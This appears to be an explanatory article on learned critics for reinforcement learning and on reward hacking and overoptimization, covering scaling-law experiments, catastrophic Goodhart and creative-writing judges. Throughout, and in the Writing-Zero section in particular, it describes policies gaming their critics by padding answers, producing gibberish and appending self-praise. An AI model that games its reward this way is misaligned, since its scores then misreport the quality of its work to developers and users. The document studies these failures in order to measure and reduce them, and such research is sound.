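# Learned critics for open-ended tasks and how AI models exploit them

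## What a learned critic is and why open-ended tasks need one

A learned critic is a model that scores another model's work. Developers use critics to train AI systems on tasks that have no answer key, usually through reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output. The output receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. For some tasks, a simple program can compute the reward. A calculator can check a sum, and a unit test (a short program that runs code and compares the result with the expected one) can check whether a function sorts a list correctly. Rewards computed this way are called verifiable rewards.

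No such program can tell whether a story is good, whether a colleague will be able to read and change a piece of code next year, or whether a research plan deserves six months of work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Which poem is better has no clear right answer, unlike the question of who the president of the United States is. Many tasks involve both kinds of question. For example, code can pass all its tests and still be unreadable.

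When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, it used learned critics for some tasks but not others. For mathematics, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check it. The team kept learned critics out of the reasoning tasks because it had observed that models tend to exploit them during large-scale training. But matching answers cannot measure helpfulness. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek's final training stage used learned critics to reward helpfulness and safety, after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

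### Reward models, value functions and LLM judges

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished output and returns one number. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which a labeller sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. To apply the same method to text, developers now take a language model, replace its word-predicting output with a layer that produces a single score, and fit the scores to the labellers' choices.

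The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Training then minimises the loss $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the chosen output already scores much higher. Suppose story A scores 2 and story B scores 1. The predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is then $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If she does prefer A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31, and the training step moves the two scores slightly further apart. If she picks B, the loss is about 1.31, and the step pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly.

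The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the labeller's choice as well as 2 and 1, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. An output can also win a comparison without being good because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer may be the less wrong of two wrong ones.

A value function scores unfinished work. Given the prompt and the first part of an output, it predicts the score that the finished output will get. In symbols, with $s_t$ for the text so far and $R$ for the final score, it estimates

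$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t],$$

the average final score if the current policy carries on from that point. To train it, developers let the policy finish many outputs, collect the scores, and adjust the value function to shrink the squared difference between each prediction and the score that eventually arrived. In an example of Lambert's, a finished answer earns 0.73, and the predictions along the way climb from 0.45 to 0.73 as the answer takes shape. The training algorithm can use such predictions to judge which parts of an output helped. They contain no fresh information about quality, though. If a reward model overrates florid endings, a value function fitted to its scores will give high marks to the openings that lead there.

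An LLM judge is a language model that grades in words and numbers, often guided only by a prompt. Under a widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge must compare two answers, give a short explanation and a verdict, and ignore the answers' order and length. For training, a developer usually wants a number for each output. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, produced this number in several ways. In the simplest, the judge received the prompt and the response and gave a mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In another, the judge also received a reference answer. In a third, it received a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria that a stronger model had written for that prompt. The judge can mark each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into a reward. Rubrics are useful even where an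 answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, notes that a check on the final answer misses the quality of the reasoning, which a rubric can cover.

Developers who use judges don't have to pay to collect human comparisons. According to Lambert, however, judges have tended to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks that test critics.

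The word "critic" also has narrower uses. In reinforcement learning, it traditionally means only the value function, which is paired with a policy called the "actor". Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains the term this way, but later uses "critic model" for a model that gives feedback on answers according to written principles. Other researchers use "critic" for models that describe an answer's faults in writing. These critiques may help a person or another model grade the answer, but reinforcement learning still needs someone or something to turn them into a score.

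### How a score changes a policy

Suppose the policy writes four stories for one prompt and a critic scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n, which means sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Here n is 4, and the user sees only the story that scored 0.9. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so new samples would come from the same distribution.

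Reinforcement learning changes the policy. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each output it computes an "advantage", a measure of how far that output beat the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The four made-up scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.255, which gives the following advantages.

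| Story | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 | Less likely |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 | Slightly less likely |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No push either way |
| D | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 | More likely |

The update then raises the probability of every word in story D, given the words before it, and lowers the probability of the words in A and B. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the algorithm limits how far a single update can go.) It reinforces all the words in D equally, whether or not they affected the score. Over thousands of prompts, the accidental effects mostly cancel out, and the features that high-scoring stories share become more common in the policy's writing.

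Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify critic error. Scores of 0.62, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.69 would have given exactly the same advantages, so a lead of 0.04, which could easily be critic error, pushes the policy as hard as a lead of 0.4. Lambert discusses this bias towards groups with little variation and a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division to avoid it.

Developers also try to stop the policy from drifting too far. The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

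$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

$P$ is the trained policy and $Q$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. If the original model opened half its stories with dialogue and half with description, and the trained policy opens 90% with dialogue, the divergence on that one choice is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows very large when the policy often produces outputs the original model would almost never produce.

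A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. At that price a move of 10 units away from the original model has to earn at least 0.4 in extra score to be worth making. The penalty puts the same price on a given amount of drift whether the writing got better or merely stranger, so it can slow the exploitation of a critic but cannot recognise it.

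### Why a higher score need not mean better work

The score that training raises is called the proxy reward, because it stands in for the quality that the developers want. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and an output can score high because it is good or because the critic overrates it. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the critic's errors as well as towards real quality. A critic is accurate on outputs like those in its training data, but training can lead the policy to produce outputs unlike any of them, where the critic's errors are likely to be larger.

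Patel gives a deliberately exaggerated example in which a reward model's training pairs were all coherent, so labellers' choices between them often came down to formatting. The reward model learns to score formatting, and because it has never had to separate sense from nonsense, it may give a high score to well-formatted gibberish. No labeller made a mistake, and the critic may predict new comparisons of the same kind very well. The failure appears only when a policy in training starts producing text of a kind that the comparisons never included. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general pattern. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality, but strong optimisation then moves the policy into regions that the critic's training data barely covered. One response is to keep the critic up to date.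 The *DeepSeekMath* team warned that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a changed policy, and tried retraining theirs on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

A policy can exploit some of a critic's errors but not others. Labellers make mistakes, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of judgments on the steps of mathematical solutions. Suppose a critic's errors are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy writes stories of identical quality. The best-scoring story of 4 will then score about 0.10 too high on average, and the best of 100 about 0.25 too high. The winner is no worse than the rest, and the policy can't learn to repeat the error, because no feature of the stories predicts which one will be scored too high next. Such noise wastes training effort without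 pushing the policy in any consistent direction. But an error tied to a feature that the policy can reproduce, such as formatting, length or a confident tone, recurs in every batch with the same sign, and each update reinforces that feature.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. The policy need not intend it; a recurring error in the proxy and an algorithm that reinforces high scores are enough. Some definitions are stricter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a proxy that tracks true quality on the outputs of some starting policy, and counts training as reward hacking only if true quality falls below that policy's level. By that standard, a policy that learned to pad its answers without making them better or worse would not be reward hacking, though it would be under the broader definition. The strict definition gives a definite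 threshold, but the broad one lets experimenters catch the problem earlier, which most of them need to do.

Even a careful developer may be unable to write a proxy reward that no policy can hack. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that this almost never holds when every policy is allowed, including randomised ones. Two reward functions that really differ can then meet the condition only if one of them is constant, and so useless for training. The result is about what is possible in principle, so a particular training run may not find the bad policies, and unhackable pairs do exist when the set of available policies is finite. Still, it suggests that the practical question about a critic is how much a policy can train against it before exploiting it.

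To answer that, developers need a reference evaluation, meaning a stronger or independent assessment that plays no part in training. Scoring the policy on new prompts with the same critic would detect overfitting, where a model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. It would not detect a policy that exploits its critic, because the same trick earns equally high scores on new prompts. Lambert explains that overfitting concerns one measure on two sets of data, whereas here the measure itself is wrong.

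A second critic can serve as an inexpensive reference evaluation. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human preferences in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They trained a policy against the first model and used the second only to score it. Both scores rose at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Those late gains came from quirks of the first model. The early gains are harder to interpret because both models learned from the same pool of comparisons, so any bias common to the pool, such as a preference for long answers, would have raised both scores. An assessment by experts, or by a much stronger model working from different instructions, shares fewer of the critic's errors and so catches more of them.

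A gap between the two scores does not by itself prove hacking, since the highest-scoring output in a batch will tend to look overrated even when the critic's errors are random. It is more informative to compare the average scores of all the policy's outputs at successive points in training. Random errors cancel out in these averages, but errors the policy has learned to produce remain. When the average proxy reward keeps rising while the reference evaluation stalls or falls, this stage is called overoptimization.

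## The 2022 simulated-judge experiment: how quality falls as the score rises

To find where overoptimization begins, researchers have to repeat the reference evaluation many times along a training run, for critics of different sizes. This would be very expensive with human assessors, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model supplied the preferences, and its score counted as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those preferences, optimised against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

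### A reward model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

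The policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons and held back a tenth to test the proxies. They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each output's reward with a value function's prediction, where GRPO uses the group average. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

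One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge". With 100 samples, its top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the gold score on this one later recovered. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell.

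### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the decline counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

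For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone. Rank the original policy's possible outputs by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score below a given output. For a single random sample, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples its density is $nu^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ could be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. The divergence is therefore

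$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Now take made-up coefficients, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. The gold score is $d - 0.25d^2$, which peaks where its slope, $1 - 0.5d$, is zero. That gives $d = 2$, or a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To find $n$, solve $\ln n - (n-1)/n = 4$. For large $n$ the fraction is almost 1, so $\ln n$ is almost 5 and $n$ is about $e^5$, or 148. (The exact solution is a little over 147.)

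| $d$ | KL (nats) | Samples needed ($n$) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

At $d = 4$ the selected outputs are no better than unselected ones, although the proxy scores them far higher. Few developers would ever draw the 24 million samples per prompt needed to reach this point, so with these coefficients best-of-n would not come close to losing all its gains in practice. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

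With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^3$, about 20, which is a KL divergence of roughly 400 nats. The real coefficients differed between the methods, but reinforcement learning still needed far more KL both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

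The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, then tested it by running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, where it still held. The reinforcement learning formula was the best of several candidates, but it can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies held up better under optimisation, and $b$ shrank smoothly as proxy size grew. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and so gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

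In these runs a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy settle closer to the original, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Their formula also suggests how much a developer might gain by retraining the critic during a run. Split a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

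$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d \ln k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of $k$, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The team did not test this prediction.

### Why selecting for a high score selects for error

Part of the gap between the two scores is ordinary regression towards the mean. Suppose the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both following bell curves centred on zero. An output with proxy score $s$ then has an expected quality of

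$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, the fraction is 0.8, and a story that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. If the two standard deviations are equal, its expected quality is only 1.5. Very high scores usually require both good work and a lucky error, so selecting for higher scores also selects for larger lucky errors.

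But in this model a higher score always means higher expected quality, so regression can explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to correlations that hold for ordinary outputs but fail at extremes. In their example, longer answers are always better within the proxy's training data, so the proxy gives higher scores to longer answers without limit. The policy then lengthens its answers past the point where length helps. In other experiments, their policies had written very long answers where a short one would have been better.

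Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of breakdown in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected the answers that a policy wrote during training and checked whether each contained any token that, in its context, fell outside the distribution of the proxy's training data. They then paired each answer with one from the original policy and tested whether the proxy and a gold model preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the answer was within the distribution and on 58.10% when it was not, where chance would give 50%. The share of out-of-distribution answers grew as training went on. Some of the pairs containing these answers may have been harder to rank, but the pattern is what one would expect if training moves a policy away from the outputs its critic can judge.

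Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the sign of an output's advantage is what the critic must get right in training. A critic can misjudge how good a story is and still push the policy the right way if it puts the story on the correct side of the group average. Their method gives less weight to outputs whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the critic's final layer. In most of their tests, on summarisation and instruction-following, it had a higher win rate than the alternatives, as judged by a gold model. These gains suggest that reversed signs cause some reward hacking, but they don't show how much.

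### When heavy-tailed error defeats a KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the critic is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that for some kinds of error no penalty, however large, can do this. The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. A power law such as $x^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed, while a bell curve and the exponential $e^{-x}$ are light-tailed.

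With heavy tails, a policy can exploit the critic by behaving almost exactly like the original model and, very rarely, producing an output with an enormous error. Pick a high threshold $t$, and raise the total probability of outputs that score above it to $10/t$. Those outputs add about 10 or more to the average reward. If the original model produced them with probability $q$, the KL cost is roughly

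$$\frac{10}{t} \ln \frac{10/t}{q}.$$

The table gives the cost for the two kinds of tail.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above $t$ | KL cost if $q = t^{-3}$ (heavy) | KL cost if $q = e^{-t}$ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining 10 units of reward takes about 10 nats at every threshold, so a penalty above 1 per nat outweighs the gain. With the heavy tail, the nats required shrink towards zero as the threshold rises, and no fixed penalty is high enough to prevent the exploit. Almost all outputs stay as they were, so true quality stays at the original model's level while the average reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

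The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that depends on the details of training. A critic with bounded scores, such as a judge whose marks lie between 0 and 1, avoids this particular failure because its errors can't be enormous.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, one reward model again looked light-tailed and the other was ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring token strings and found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. A stronger search might have found a more exploitable string, since no one can check them all.

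Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, yet Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make the output worse.

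When the size of a critic's errors depends on the quality of the output, selecting for high scores can do harm even if the critic is right on average. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The critic is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the average. On outputs closer to the average, its errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average out to zero. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74. For outputs that score above 3, the average drops to about 0.34, because hardly any outputs are truly that good and most of those that pass are mediocre ones whose scores were raised by error.

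### Later tests of the curves

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a policy straight from preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula, $d(a - b \ln d)$, also describes the results of these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

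Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$.

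This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and the two could be told apart only on the larger proxies. With either fit, the returns diminish steeply. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern held when the team randomly reversed a third of the labels.

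Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. It caps the achievable gain at a multiple of $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln M$, the comparisons contain no information that could justify moving the policy further. A developer should therefore allow more drift as the data grows, but only logarithmically. The experiments tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing samples. Aouad and colleagues leave actual policy training and human preferences to future work.

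### Why benchmark accuracy is a weak guide

Fitting such a curve for every candidate critic takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose a critic by its benchmark accuracy, usually measured as how often it scores the better of two answers higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested how well benchmark accuracy predicts overoptimization for 14 reward models in mathematics, where an answer key can serve as the reference evaluation. They fitted Gao's best-of-n curve to the proxy scores and to the true results, and measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one. They then tried 16 benchmark designs. One followed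 the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and paired a correct human solution with an incorrect one from GPT-4. Accuracy on this design explained 1% to 3% of the variation in overoptimization. Accuracy on a design with three correct and three incorrect solutions from various models explained 84% to 94%.

The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written versions of them 407, so in the RewardBench design a critic could often distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones by length or style. That shortcut stops working when a policy writes all the answers in a similar style. The better design requires every correct solution to outscore every incorrect one, which is closer to what a critic must do in best-of-n. But the designs that tracked overoptimization most closely were not the best at predicting PPO training results, so Kim and colleagues advise against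 tuning a benchmark solely to track overoptimization.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also found that how well a benchmark predicts a critic's usefulness depends on how the critic is used. Across 113 reward models, scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16. For PPO, which they ran with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor critics, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some top scorers did badly because they were built on a model whose later training differed from the policy's, even though both descended from the same Llama base model. Results were also worse when the critic's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a general reason to expect benchmark scores and training results to disagree. A benchmark measures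 accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, whereas in training the critic scores only what the current policy writes.

*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two LLM judges that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward climbed steadily under both judges, but on outside tests of coding, science and instruction-following, one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

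### The gold judge is also a model

Gao's experiment measures how far a proxy departs from a larger reward model, called the gold model, but it cannot measure how far the gold model departs from people's judgments. In the riddle about the thing full of holes, the gold model scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and a later winner, which described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles, at 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as the better answer. Gao and colleagues call this missing source of error the main limitation of their work. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimization but would still reward the gold model's mistakes.

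The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. As in the split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues, a bias common to both would raise both scores, so true quality may peak earlier than the curves show. The policies were too weak to manipulate a critic deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

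Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to human judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, then cast 12,190 votes on the results, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Because people judged only one finished policy per reward model, the votes compare the reward models but don't show when during training people would have stopped seeing improvement.

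## Creative writing: training against a learned judge of prose

Even expert readers disagree about fiction, so it is hard to say what a critic of prose should predict. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten experts ran pass-or-fail tests of creativity on 48 short stories, some from the *New Yorker* and some by language models, and recorded more than 2,000 verdicts. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), their agreement came to a kappa of 0.41. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

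$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_c}{1 - p_c},$$

where $p$ is how often two readers agree and $p_c$ is how often they would agree by chance. On a test that half the stories pass, $p_c$ is 50%, so a kappa of 0.41 means that two experts agree about 70% of the time.

The verdicts of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 on the same tests barely correlated with the experts'. Those models are old, but *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) still found only weak agreement between LLM judges and people on human-written stories. The rank correlation for surprise was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

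LLM judges agree with one another. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), three of them rated stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and their agreement was between 0.86 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a second LLM judge agrees with the first, it may therefore be only because both favor the same kind of writing.

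The survey also notes that LLM ratings agree well with human ratings when ranking whole story-writing systems, but much less well when judging individual stories. Reinforcement learning depends on judging individual stories, because an algorithm such as GRPO compares the scores of several stories written by the same policy.

### Critics trained on professional writers' edits

Better training data can improve a critic. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 4,729 judgments of writing quality and found that prompted LLMs scored at most a few points above the 50% expected from guessing, and some scored below it. In one example, an LLM preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature.

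They then trained critics on paragraphs that a language model had drafted and professional writers had edited, counting each edited version as better than its draft. Each edit shows what a professional would change in a particular text, whereas an ordinary comparison may force a labeller to choose between two bad texts that differ in many ways. Trained on only 1,000 such pairs of drafts and edits, the best critic reached 74% accuracy on the benchmark.

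The researchers used the critic for best-of-n selection, generating several revisions of a draft and keeping the one it scored highest. Nine experienced writers agreed with the critic's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point out of ten. Best-of-n is mild optimisation, and the critic might do worse against a policy trained on its scores for thousands of steps.

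### Writing-Zero: comparing each text with a random sibling

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a policy against a critic of mostly Chinese prose. They started with about 200,000 human preference pairs from their company, Alibaba, of which 30,000 concerned writing. They trained a conventional reward model on the full set, used it to rescore the writing pairs, and kept the roughly 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and far above the other. This filtering removes doubtful labels, but it may also pass the reward model's biases on to the critic trained on the remaining pairs.

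The second critic is an LLM judge that compares two texts. It writes principles suited to the task, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. It first learned from critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to favour the text shown first. The team therefore kept a pair only if Claude picked the human-preferred text in both orders. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for agreeing with the human label.

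To train the policy, the algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt, picks one at random as the reference, and has the judge compare every answer with it. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. If an answer beats a fraction $p$ of its group, its average advantage over all possible references is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so an answer that beats three quarters of the group gets +0.5 on average. The size of the lead is irrelevant, and a win by a tenth of a point pushes the policy as hard as a win by five points. When the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly all the comparisons come out the same way, and the algorithm discards the group. With 16 answers, it would discard a split of 13 wins and 3 losses but keep one of 12 and 4.

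Jia and colleagues compared this method with GRPO against the conventional reward model, starting both from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| | Conventional reward model | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's accuracy on creative-writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Policy's score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Policy's score on the team's own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
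| Share of the average answer spent on explaining or praising itself | 22% | 4% |

The more accurate critic produced the worse policy. Some of that policy's answers turned into gibberish, yet it had the highest WritingBench score of the models tested. The problem showed up on the team's own test, which was scored by a separate reward model fitted to human judgments of answers to the same prompts. The policy had also learned to append passages about how well its text met the request, and these make up about three fifths of its extra length. The experiment changed the critic, the critic's data and the training algorithm at once, so the improvement can't be credited to pairwise judging alone.

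### "Rewarding Creativity": a critic that learned from screenwriters

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) isolated the critic's contribution more cleanly. Its critic reads character profiles, the plot so far, an outline and two possible continuations, then reasons about both and picks one. According to the main text, professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs, but according to an appendix, the preference data came from LLM annotations, so it is unclear how much the critic reflects human preferences.

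Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning for each pair. The critic first learned to imitate about 1,400 examples in which Gemini's choice had matched the label whichever text came first. It then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining labelled pairs and on new pairs where several LLMs agreed. On 500 test pairs judged by screenwriters, the critic was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size.

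The conventional reward model in *Writing-Zero* was more accurate than the judge, but it had learned from about 20 times as many pairs. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, also found that trained reward models did better, though they were scoring feedback on stories rather than the stories themselves. Their reward models' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.38 for a group of LLM judges. No format of critic performs best consistently across these studies.

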